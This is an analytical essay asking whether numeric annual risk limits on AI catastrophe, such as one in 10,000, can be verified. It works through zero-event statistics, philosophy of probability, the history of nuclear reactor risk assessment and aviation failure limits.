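# Can numeric limits on unprecedented AI catastrophes be verified?

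## What observation can say about a limit of one in ten thousand a year

A numeric risk limit is a stated maximum probability, usually per year, for a stated harm. Regulators in several industries have adopted such limits. A table in *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the United States figure for damage to a nuclear reactor's core as one in 10,000 a year, and the figure for a space launch's overall risk to the public as one in 10,000 per launch. Some people now propose a similar limit on the risk that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, causes mass death or human extinction. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, one commenter accepted a chance of extinction of about one in 10,000 for each new GPT (OpenAI's series of language models), given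 the benefits of AI.

That figure is per model, so ten such models in a year, at one in 10,000 each, would bring the yearly probability to about one in 1,000. Freitas-Groff (2023), who collected past events that might serve as comparisons for an AI catastrophe, notes that some dangers, such as an asteroid strike, have a natural yearly rate, while others are tied to a single occasion, such as the creation of a particular technology. A yearly limit suits the first kind, which most of the arithmetic below assumes.

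Writers on AI also call a numeric limit a risk threshold or a risk tolerance. The number to compare with it is a risk estimate, a calculated or judged probability of the harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung contrast risk thresholds with the more popular capability thresholds, levels of AI ability beyond which a developer deems a system too risky. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

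It is extremely hard to evaluate whether a limit is being met when the harm has never happened. Suppose a government adopts a limit of one in 10,000 a year and ten years pass without a catastrophe. One would expect that if the limit were being met, but also if the true yearly probability were one in 100, which is 100 times the limit. The difference matters in practice, because over a century one in 10,000 a year adds up to about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe, and one in 100 a year to about 63%.

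### The arithmetic of quiet years

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that *p* is constant and the years are independent. The probability of *n* years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A few examples show how slowly this probability diverges for different values of *p* as *n* grows.

| Yearly probability | Chance of 10 quiet years | Chance of 100 quiet years |
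|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a record under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. For ten years without a catastrophe, the ratio between an annual rate of one in 10,000 and one of one in 100 is 0.999 divided by 0.904, or about 1.1. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would end the decade 52.5% confident in the lower one. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Against a rate of one in 1,000, which is still ten times the limit, it would take about 3,300.

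Surgeons face a milder version of this problem when they have performed an operation repeatedly without a particular disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a simple formula to them. If *n* patients have had no such event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability *p* is 3/*n*. This bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing no events is only 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an event. For a risk from systems that operate over time, a trial is a system-year, meaning one system operating for one year.

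Eypasch and colleagues restrict the formula to *n* above 30, so a single decade needs the exact version, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10). The answer is about 26%. In other words, ten quiet years for one world exclude, at the usual 95% level, only constant rates above roughly one in four a year. (The 95% describes how often the method's bounds would hold over many uses. It is not a 95% probability that this particular rate lies below the bound.)

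A system with a true rate of exactly one in 10,000 a year would have only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 system-years without an event, so it would nearly always fail a test that allowed no events, despite meeting the limit. For a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000 a year.

Surgeons can at least pool patients across hospitals, and road safety has even more cases to draw on. Alvin Weinberg's essay *Science and Its Limits* argues that predictions of an accident's probability become more reliable as accidents accumulate. In its example, one could forecast car deaths in 1986 very well and serious reactor accidents that year much less well. Many reactors run at once and build up a joint record, but the world as a whole adds only one year of experience each year. If each AI system posed a separate danger, 3,000 running independently would supply the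 required experience in a decade. But copies of one model share its flaws, developers replace models with different ones, and a global catastrophe caused by any one system would affect them all.

Assuming a constant rate also overstates how much evidence years without a catastrophe provide. If most of the danger comes from a system that nobody has built yet, the years before it arrives will be equally quiet whether that system turns out to be safe or lethal. The likelihood ratio for those years is then exactly 1, however many there are.

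Bayesian statistics can produce an estimate from even a short record, because it combines the record with a prior distribution (what someone believes about the rate before seeing the data), but the estimate may then depend heavily on the prior. After ten quiet years, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. A uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, gives an expected rate of 1 in 12 for the next year, while the Jeffreys prior gives 1 in 22. A person who starts with an expectation of one in 10,000, held firmly enough to count as 10,000 years of experience, finishes at one in 10,010. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that are possible but absent from the data, warns of this conflict between supposedly neutral priors. It recommends putting all the available information into the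 prior and using the whole resulting distribution. It also cautions against treating the 95% upper bound as a safe stand-in for the rate, because a deliberately pessimistic figure can backfire in later calculations about what to do. This is sound advice for someone who has information to put in, but in the AI case the result depends almost entirely on the prior, and a critic may fairly ask what supports it.

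One observation would settle a good deal. A catastrophe in a given year has probability 0.01 under one hypothesis and 0.0001 under the other, so a single one would favour the rate of one in 100 by a factor of 100. After ten quiet years and a catastrophe in the eleventh the combined factor would still be about 90. But the catastrophe is the thing the limit exists to prevent, and if it takes the form of extinction, nobody is left to draw the conclusion. (That nobody can ever observe the fatal outcome also distorts what survivors may infer from survival, a problem familiar from the debate over particle colliders.)

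### A frequency, a model output or a credence

The arithmetic so far has treated the yearly probability as a fixed feature of the world that a long enough record would reveal. People who state a number like one in 10,000 do not always mean that. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (2005), the philosopher of technology Sven Ove Hansson insists on distinguishing probabilities based on observed frequencies from those based on experts' estimates. He separately discusses a third procedure, which combines the probabilities of smaller events.

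On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of similar cases in which an event happens. Hansson gives the example of an airbag. To learn how often the airbag in one car model fails to release in a collision, one can collect data on that model's collisions. For a new model with a substantially changed design, the old statistics are a poor guide, and for severe accidents in nuclear reactors he finds too few cases to support an estimate. For an AI catastrophe, there are no cases. One can still speak meaningfully of the share of worlds like this one in which a catastrophe would happen each year, but those worlds are only imagined.

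The number may instead come from a model. An analyst traces the chains of smaller failures that could lead to the accident, estimates the probability of each failure, and combines them. There are often records of the smaller failures even when there are none of the accident. Hansson describes a plant that has an accident if two safety valves both fail, each with a chance of one in 500 a year. Multiplying gives one in 250,000 (his text has one in 25,000, evidently a slip). But multiplication is right only if the failures are independent, and one careless maintenance crew or one episode of extreme heat may disable both valves. If the second valve failed half the times the first did, the true figure would be one in 1,000, or 250 times higher. No method guarantees that the analyst has thought of every chain, either. Hansson concludes that these models, which engineers call fault trees, are good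 for finding weak points but cannot establish the total level of risk.

A similar calculation for AI might multiply the chance that a model acquires some dangerous ability, the chance that somebody tries to use it for mass harm, and the chance that every safeguard fails. With invented values of one in 10, one in 20 and one in 50, the product is one in 10,000. On this reading, a model meets the limit if the product stays below it, but any error in the estimates or omission from the list carries over into the result.

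The remaining possibility is that the number is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, developed this account in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached it independently, and his classic statement of it is *La prévision* (de Finetti 1937). Both defined credences in terms of betting. To have a credence of one in 10,000 in a catastrophe this year is, roughly, to regard one dollar as a fair price for a ticket that pays 10,000 dollars if it happens. For extinction the bet has to be hypothetical, since nobody could collect. Suppose that someone gives one in 10,000 to an AI catastrophe of any kind, including extinction, but one in 1,000 to human extinction from AI. A bookmaker can sell this person an extinction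 ticket for ten dollars and buy a catastrophe ticket from them for one. The person loses nine dollars if nothing happens, and also if extinction comes, because the two payouts cancel. Any lesser catastrophe costs them 10,000 dollars more. Credences that obey the rules of probability are immune to such guaranteed losses, and Ramsey and de Finetti called them consistent or coherent. De Finetti also denied that there is any objective probability for a credence to match.

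Coherence is a weak constraint, because a person who gives the catastrophe a probability of one in 10,000 and a person who gives it one in 100 can both be coherent. Choosing between them requires some other basis, and much of the later dispute over AI limits is about what that basis could be.

Risk analysts have largely accepted credences, or subjective probabilities, for cases without a record. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) summarise the field's reasons in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. Frequencies capture variation among similar cases but cannot describe uncertainty that comes from ignorance of how the world works, so risk scientists often turn to subjective probabilities. The paper's authors suggest giving a range where one number would claim too much, comparing probabilities with familiar chances such as coin tosses, and stating how strong the supporting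 knowledge is. One in 10,000 lies between the chances of thirteen and fourteen heads in a row, and one in 100 between those of six and seven. But if an assessor's honest range for the yearly probability runs from one in 100,000 to one in 100, it includes the limit of one in 10,000, and the assessor cannot say whether the world meets that limit.

It is important not to present a rough judgment as if it were a calculated probability. Hansson uses the term "tuxedo syndrome" for risk analysts' habit of treating decisions about new technology like bets at a roulette table, where anyone can work out the odds. Hansson compares these decisions instead to entering an unmapped jungle, where the explorer knows there are snakes but not how many, and where there may be dangerous species nobody has heard of. A limit of one in 10,000 looks like a calculated probability however its proponents arrived at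 it.

### Popper on finite records

The worry that no record can test a probability is older than the AI debate, and in its strict form it applies to common events as well as rare ones. Karl Popper held that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, and he admitted that probability statements gave him trouble. *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper 1959), the English version of a 1934 German book, considers the hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time. If the coin came up heads on every toss, anyone would drop the hypothesis in practice, but the tosses would not contradict it. If the hypothesis is true, every finite run of tosses, however lopsided, has a probability above zero, and in a long enough series we should expect such a run. Counting how often lopsided runs occur does not help, because a cluster of them is just one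 longer lopsided run. The hypothesis cannot be verified either, because no number of tosses can establish that the frequency is one half and will always remain so.

A century without a catastrophe would not prove that the risk is within one in 10,000 a year, and a catastrophe next year would not disprove it. Even ten lesser catastrophes in ten successive years would have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ at that rate, which is extremely small but not zero.

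Popper still had to explain how physicists routinely test probability hypotheses. He also saw that chance could "explain" any regularity. If particles move at random and the world lasts long enough, it is nearly certain that at some time they will all happen to move as the law of gravity requires. Popper thought such explanations worthless. His solution was for scientists to decide never to explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents. In practice they neglect extreme improbabilities, and if they can reproduce a deviation from a probability estimate, they treat the estimate as false. An isolated deviation is not enough to reject it. All the molecules of a gas might for a moment crowd into one part of their container, but a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could never rule out a mistake in the observation.

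Any such rule needs a decision about how improbable is improbable enough. Popper argued that the choice hardly matters in typical physics, because a measurable quantity like gas pressure results from so many collisions that moving the cut-off by orders of magnitude barely shifts the predicted range. With one world and a decade of data, the choice does matter, and the data don't determine it. If the yearly rate is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about one in 1,000. Someone who neglects anything rarer than one in 100 would therefore conclude from a single catastrophe that the world had been over the limit, while someone who neglects only what is rarer than one in 10,000 would not.

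Popper's demand for reproducibility, taken literally, would forbid drawing this conclusion from a single catastrophe. That seems too strict for policy. A catastrophe that yields a likelihood ratio of 100 is strong evidence even though nobody can or should repeat it, and investigators would have much more evidence than the number of events. Weinberg observes that science can often analyse a rare event after it happens but has great difficulty predicting when one will occur. Popper moved some way in this direction in notes added to the English edition, where he describes agreement between a probability hypothesis and a record as a matter of degree and leaves it to mathematical statistics to determine the degree. That helps with long records, but not with a record of ten years without a catastrophe.

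He also objected to credences. He argued that an observed frequency can deviate from another frequency but not from a degree of belief, so a theory that starts from belief can never explain why probability predictions succeed. De Finetti had a reply for events that come in series. If a person thinks the order of the outcomes is irrelevant, so that any arrangement of the same hits and misses is equally probable, then their credences behave as if there were an unknown underlying frequency. Their forecast for the next case also moves towards the observed share as the record grows, unless they ruled out some frequencies from the start. This convergence needs a long record, which the AI case lacks.

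### The objection as an argument

With these pieces in place, one can state the objection to a numeric limit on AI catastrophe in three lines:

1. A numeric risk limit has content only if some observation could bear on whether people are complying with it.
2. No observation could bear on whether people are complying with a limit of one in 10,000 a year on a kind of AI catastrophe that has never happened.
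3. So a limit of one in 10,000 a year on such a catastrophe has no content.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but their plausibility depends on what it means for an observation to "bear on" compliance. If the observation must contradict the claim of compliance outright, premise 2 is true, but for Popper's reason, which applies to coins and gases as well. Premise 1 would then imply that every probability statement in physics is empty, a result that Popper called clearly unacceptable. If any shift in the odds is enough, premise 2 is false, since ten years without a catastrophe shift them by a factor of 1.1. The version worth arguing about lies between these two and requires evidence that could distinguish compliance from, say, a hundredfold breach before the harm occurs. The arithmetic shows that the bare count of catastrophes will not provide such evidence within any period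 that matters to policy.

Defenders of numeric limits have three answers. One is that the figure of one in 10,000 a year looks like a measurement but is a judgment about how much danger people should tolerate and how strict precautions should be. This answer denies premise 1, because such a judgment can have content, and people can argue over it, even if no observation bears on whether the world's catastrophe rate is below the figure.

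Those who read the number as a credence deny premise 2. For them, compliance means that a well-informed forecaster's credence stays below the limit, and observation helps show how far to trust the forecaster. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and scoring rules can grade their record on other questions. New evidence about AI systems should also change the credence itself, long before any catastrophe.

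The commitment answer also denies premise 2, but because of what it takes "complying" to mean. A company might promise to estimate the risk before each release, publish the estimate and its basis, and withhold the model if the estimate exceeds one in 10,000. Outsiders could check whether it did each of those things without knowing how likely a catastrophe is.

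## Nuclear reactor limits that the accident record could test

Some factual questions are scientifically meaningful but would take too much time or money to answer. Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, called them trans-scientific. One of his examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, which calculations at the time put at around one in 10 million a year for each reactor. Checking that figure directly would require building, say, 1,000 reactors, running them for 10,000 years and counting the accidents. Another example was whether 150 millirems of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, which would take about eight billion mice to test directly.

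A letter to the journal Minerva, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, argued that Weinberg should separate questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Whether a reactor limit can be tested depends largely on how low it is. By the surgeons' formula, 500 reactors would need 60 years without an accident to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). A bound of one in 10 million would take them 60,000 years. Refuting a claimed rate can take much less time than confirming it, because a few early accidents are strong evidence against it. Unlike AI, nuclear power has both a limit of one in 10,000 and thousands of reactor-years to compare it with.

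### A probability for an accident that had never happened

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, polled experts and put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

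A probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, replaces this kind of guess with a model of the sort that Hansson discusses, built from many smaller estimates. The analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken coolant pipe. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system the plant would then need works or fails. Some paths through the tree end with a safe reactor and others with molten fuel. For each safety system the analysts also draw a fault tree, which traces the system's failure back to the stuck valves, failed pumps and operator mistakes that could cause it.

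Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency cooling needs one valve and at least one of two pumps. If each pump fails one time in 20 and the valve three times in 400, emergency cooling fails about one time in 100 (1/400 for both pumps together, plus 3/400 for the valve). If a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, pipe breaks cause about one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years. Other disturbances that force the reactor to shut down are called transients, and the fuel still gives off heat after a shutdown. If a reactor has four transients each year and the systems that remove this heat fail one time in 100,000, transients add four meltdowns in 100,000 reactor-years. The total is five meltdowns in 100,000 reactor-years, most of them caused by these everyday disturbances.

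The real calculation took Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and about 60 other people three years. Their report, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), covered the water-cooled reactors then in use in the United States and gave a median estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. They reported a median because they gave the inputs ranges, which produced a distribution of answers. They explained that they had to estimate the risk because no American commercial plant had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. They left it to society at large to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

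The executive summary was much more confident than this suggests. It put any particular person's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion, and gave its probabilities an uncertainty factor of only five in either direction. It also described some 200 reactor-years without melted fuel as significant. The physicist Suvrat Raju points out in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) that this record had no bearing on a claimed rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years, because even if the true rate had been one in 1,000, the chance of such a record would have been 82%.

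In 1977, in response to strong criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The study did not account for operators improvising during an accident, which pushed the estimates up. Its poor treatment of common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several systems at once, pushed them down. The reviewers were sure, however, that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much.

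The size of the error bounds matters because the study's median was half the limit of one in 10,000, so an error of a factor of two would be enough to reach the limit. When an interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right but impossible to check by measurement, he agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* defended the study, estimating that its mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but still found its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

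Lewis and colleagues still judged the method sound. They wanted the NRC to use it more widely wherever analysts had adequate data, or enough expertise to supply "credible subjective probabilities". One member, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he was not convinced analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the core-melt rate was well below the level that experience had already ruled out.

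The NRC announced that it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable, but it kept the method. It later set goals of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity. As Raju describes them, these are goals for PRA estimates. A plant meets the core damage goal if its calculated frequency is below one in 10,000, and nobody checks this by counting accidents. Other countries also rely on calculated estimates. Indian licensing guidelines ask for a PRA estimate below one in 100,000 for new plants. In Britain, EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA*, part of the safety case for a new reactor, states that its probabilistic studies gave reasonable assurance that the plant met its safety objectives.

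So an inspector can check compliance with the nuclear limits by seeing whether the operator did the calculation, whether the failure data are sound and whether the total is below the limit. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission also combines these numbers with engineers' qualitative judgment. The accident record is relevant to a separate question, whether reactors in fact melt less often than once in 10,000 reactor-years.

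### Weinberg's test

In 1979, a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after only about 700 reactor-years of experience with light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. At Rasmussen's median rate, the chance of a melt that early was about 3.4%. When Weinberg returned to the subject in *Science and Its Limits* in 1985, he thought that differences between this reactor and those Rasmussen had studied could explain most of the discrepancy.

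He then looked at the years since the accident, in which the world's light-water reactors had run for another 1,500 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate were one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, as the engineer David Okrent had suggested, the chance of that would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. Weinberg concluded with 78% confidence, in the same sense as the surgeons' 95%, that the rate was lower. Rasmussen had by then allowed that his estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten, which would put the rate as high as one in 2,000. The record since the accident gave only about 50% confidence that the rate was below even that limit.

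One weakness of this test is that it starts counting just after an accident. Including the earlier period gives one melt in 2,200 reactor-years. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of one melt or none in that time is about 35%, so the confidence that the rate is lower drops from 78% to 65%. Starting in 1979 is reasonable if the industry learned so much from Three Mile Island that its earlier experience is no longer relevant. That is a judgment, and 1,500 reactor-years are too few to settle it.

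Weinberg expected the judgment to matter less as the accident record grew. He calculated that if 500 light-water reactors operated until 2000 without another core melt, there would be 95% confidence that the melt rate was no higher than one in 3,000.

The accidents that followed show how much depends on what one counts. The table gives Raju's list of core-damage accidents at commercial reactors, with reactor types added and his 1977 date for Three Mile Island corrected.

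| Accident | Year | Reactors damaged | Light-water reactor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Laurent A-1, France | 1969 | 1 | No (gas-cooled, graphite) |
| Three Mile Island 2, United States | 1979 | 1 | Yes |
| Saint-Laurent A-2, France | 1980 | 1 | No (gas-cooled, graphite) |
| Chernobyl 4, Soviet Union | 1986 | 1 | No (water-cooled, graphite) |
| Greifswald 5, East Germany | 1989 | 1 | Yes |
| Fukushima Daiichi 1, 2 and 3, Japan | 2011 | 3 | Yes |

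Chernobyl did not affect Weinberg's forecast, because its reactor used graphite to slow the neutrons. The partial meltdown at Greifswald, soon after the reactor was commissioned, did affect it if that event counts as a core melt. Counting one melt in roughly 9,000 reactor-years would have raised the 95% upper bound in 2000 from one in 3,000 to about one in 1,900 per reactor-year. With or without Greifswald, the record up to 2000 was too short to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

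### Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight core-damage accidents in that time, or one per 1,900 reactor-years or so. Five released large amounts of radioactivity, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. If the three Fukushima reactors count as a single accident, the totals fall to six core-damage accidents and three large releases.

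Raju compares this record with the core-damage frequencies claimed for new reactors. France's Areva gave about one in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and the American company Westinghouse gave about one in two million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear operator gave one in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam. All three figures are far below one in 100,000, the level below which the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in a study of five American plants, urged caution because of the remaining uncertainties in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

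Raju's Bayesian calculation starts by treating all accident rates as equally probable and then updates on the accident record. Let *T* be the number of reactor-years, *n* the number of accidents and λ a claimed rate far below the observed one. The probability that the true rate is λ or lower is then approximately (λ*T*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*n* + 1)!. For the Kudankulam figure, λ*T* is about 0.0015, and with Fukushima counted once the probability is 4 × 10⁻²⁴. For the EPR it is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Raju warns that these probabilities are not precise because the model is simplified, but no plausible correction would make it credible that the reactors in the record were this safe.

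Manufacturers could object that the accidents happened to old designs, so Raju also tries a model in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience. The EPR's figure still has a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹, even when Fukushima counts as one accident. But he also assumes that safety has improved by at most a factor of 50 since the first reactors, which means today's rate can be at most about 12 times lower than the average over the whole record. The manufacturers claim an improvement of several hundred times, so the model rules out most of it in advance. I think the better argument against them is that earlier claims of this kind failed. The three reactors that melted at Fukushima were of General Electric design. In 1966, according to a history that Raju cites, the company had put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year by multiplying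 one in 100 for each of three subsystems.

If the world's reactors had truly averaged the NRC's goal of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, about 1.5 accidents would be expected in 15,247 reactor-years. The chance of eight or more would be about two in 10,000, provided that accidents are independent. The three at Fukushima were not, since one tsunami caused them all. Raju counts them separately because each reactor contributes its own years to the total, and this is correct for calculating the average number of melts per reactor-year. For judging how surprising the record is, however, the three should count as one event, which leaves six. The chance of six or more independent accidents would be about 0.5%, which is still low enough to reject the hypothesis that reactors of all types have averaged one in 10,000 over their whole history.

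That hypothesis is broader than anything the NRC adopted, and narrowing it weakens the result. Light-water reactors account for five of the eight damaged cores, at three sites. These reactors ran for fewer than the full 15,247 reactor-years, so at a rate of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of five or more damaged cores would be at most 2%, and the chance of accidents at three or more sites at most 20%. Only one of the eight damaged cores was in the United States, where the goal applies.

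Improvement over time matters even more. Under Raju's second model and his prior assumptions, the probability that the *current* rate is at or below one in 10,000 is about 12% if Fukushima counts as three accidents and about 60% if it counts as one. His accident dates contain small errors (one list also has Chernobyl in 1984), but these change the probabilities much less than the choice about Fukushima does. Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years are therefore enough to refute a rate of one in a million for the reactors in that record, but not to establish whether today's reactors meet a limit of one in 10,000.

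Safety officials and the industry can use this room for interpretation to excuse almost any accident. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) argues that public accounts of the accident allowed experts in risk assessment to disown it and so preserve the credibility of their calculations. Analysts can have good reasons to set an accident aside, such as a reactor design that nobody builds any more. But if they decide only after each accident that it was unrepresentative, no record could count against their estimates. For a fair test, they would have to say in advance which reactors and kinds of damage count.

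### What reactor estimates lack

In *Empires built on sand* (2020), the sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana see a more basic problem in reactor safety assessments than a few wrong numbers. They start from science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers establish what they know. Scholars in that field hold that every test and model involves judgment, so no proof is perfect. These scholars still accept most engineering claims, because people can see that bridges stay up and phones connect. Downer and Ramana argue that reactor safety assessments draw on the authority of engineering without having this practical confirmation.

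Engineers must state a reactor's accident rate before it runs, and no design ever runs for enough reactor-years to confirm a rate of one in a million. They have to infer the rate from component tests and models of how the components interact. In most engineering, a model only has to be good enough, and people soon notice if it isn't. A model supporting a claim of one in a million has to be almost perfect, because omitting a single cause with a frequency of one in 10,000 would make the answer wrong by a factor of 100, and the omission may go unnoticed until an accident.

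The AP1000 reactor's emergency cooling system lowers the calculated risk, but the new design also removes some of the experience that would support the calculation. Most reactors need electric pumps for emergency cooling, and at Fukushima flooding knocked out the generators that should have powered them. In the AP1000, valves open a tank in the roof, water runs down over the hot steel vessel around the reactor and evaporates, and rising air carries away the heat. This works for up to 72 hours without outside power. Such a system is plausibly safer, but the industry's decades of experience are with pumps, and critics have raised new concerns. For example, Arnold Gundersen, a former industry executive, argued that the openings that let air into the outer building would make radioactive leaks more likely and more serious.

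Downer and Ramana also argue that anyone who doubts the estimate should doubt the reactor too, because engineers design a reactor with the same knowledge they use to predict its failures. If they have missed a way for it to fail, they have also failed to guard against it. I find this argument only partly convincing. Weinberg observed in 1972 that engineers who are unsure about a material usually overdesign, and a plant with generous margins can be safer than anyone can demonstrate. However, margins do not help much against causes that nobody considered. Fukushima had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had a one in ten chance of failing in a year and the failures were independent, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

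### What PRA is good for

Some defenders of PRA reply that its critics misunderstand its probabilities. On their view, a core-damage frequency is an explicit statement of the analysts' degree of belief, given everything they know about the plant. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served as an NRC commissioner, argued for this reading, and the Lewis group was willing to accept similar "subjective probabilities". If the number is a degree of belief, the fact that nobody has measured it is not an objection.

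This is a good reply to the complaint that PRA numbers are meaningless, but it makes the very low ones harder to defend. Downer and Ramana point out that it would be odd for an expert to be 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80% certain that this figure is correct. Someone who treats probability as belief has to combine the two. Suppose an analyst has 80% confidence in a PRA that puts the accident rate at one in 10 million per reactor-year, and thinks the rate is one in 10,000 if the PRA is wrong. The analyst's overall probability of an accident is then about two in 100,000 per reactor-year, 200 times the PRA's figure. So a PRA's result matches the analyst's degree of belief only if the analyst has almost no doubt about the model.

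The bets people accept should also reflect their credences. Indian law allows the plant's operator to recover some of the cost of an accident from a supplier of substandard equipment, and foreign suppliers have refused to accept even this limited liability. Raju takes their refusal as evidence that the industry does not believe its own figures. The law caps total compensation at about 25 billion rupees, so if the probability of an accident were one in 10 million a year, the fair premium would be 2,500 rupees a year. Suppliers who feared that a future government would ignore the cap might plan for the 200 billion dollars of damage that some estimates give for Fukushima, but the fair premium would still be only 20,000 dollars a year. Insurers charge more than the fair price for such large losses, and companies dislike legal uncertainty. We therefore cannot infer from the refusal what probability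 the suppliers had in mind, though it is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief in one in 10 million.

A more modest defence, close to Hansson's verdict on fault trees, is that analysts can use PRA to compare risks and find weak points even if the total is unreliable. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg considers two similar reactors, one with two auxiliary feedwater systems and the other with one. The ratio of their risks is much more trustworthy than either risk alone, because the reactors share nearly everything else and most errors cancel. He also argues that a reactor is safer once its owners have corrected the deficiencies that a PRA revealed, even if nobody can say how much safer. I would add that the ratio has to account for common causes of failure, since a second feedwater system helps little in a flood that disables both.

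The best evidence for this defence is Three Mile Island, the accident that first cast doubt on Rasmussen's number. His team had found that transients, small losses of coolant and human error contributed a lot to the total risk. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later, an interruption of the feedwater supply at Three Mile Island led to a small loss of coolant through a stuck valve, and the operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study's ranking of dangers was a better guide than its estimate of total risk. Regulators can also use the same models after something has gone wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a broken emergency pump, whose importance a risk study can help to assess.

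None of this shows that a plant's risk is below one in 10,000. Someone who trusts PRA only for comparisons has a reason to fix the largest contributors to the risk, but no reason to treat a total of one in 11,000 as acceptable and one in 9,000 as a violation. Woody Epstein, a risk analyst for decades, draws this conclusion about his own profession in *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA*. He calls the numerical results "highly suspect", partly because the models have become too large for anyone to review, and argues that the value of a PRA comes from building it and questioning its assumptions.

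Weinberg gave regulators similar advice in the same essay, published in the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986). He recommended that they work with the uncertainty where they can put bounds on it, and that they change the question where the bounds are too wide to mean anything, so that a regulation does not depend on an answer nobody can give. The NRC's goal for core damage partly changes the question in this way, since a plant's owners can show that their estimate is below one in 10,000 but cannot show that the true rate is.

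## Aircraft software, the Space Shuttle and failure rates too low to test

The aviation limit looks far stricter than the nuclear one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, requires any catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a failure condition as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Extremely improbable means a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

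Much of the limit's apparent strictness comes from stating it per flight hour. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year would have a chance of about one in 114,000 of suffering a given catastrophic failure condition at the limiting rate. The limit applies separately to each condition, so an aircraft with 100 of them, all at the limit, would have a yearly chance of about one in 1,100. That is looser than the reactor goal of one core melt in 10,000 years.

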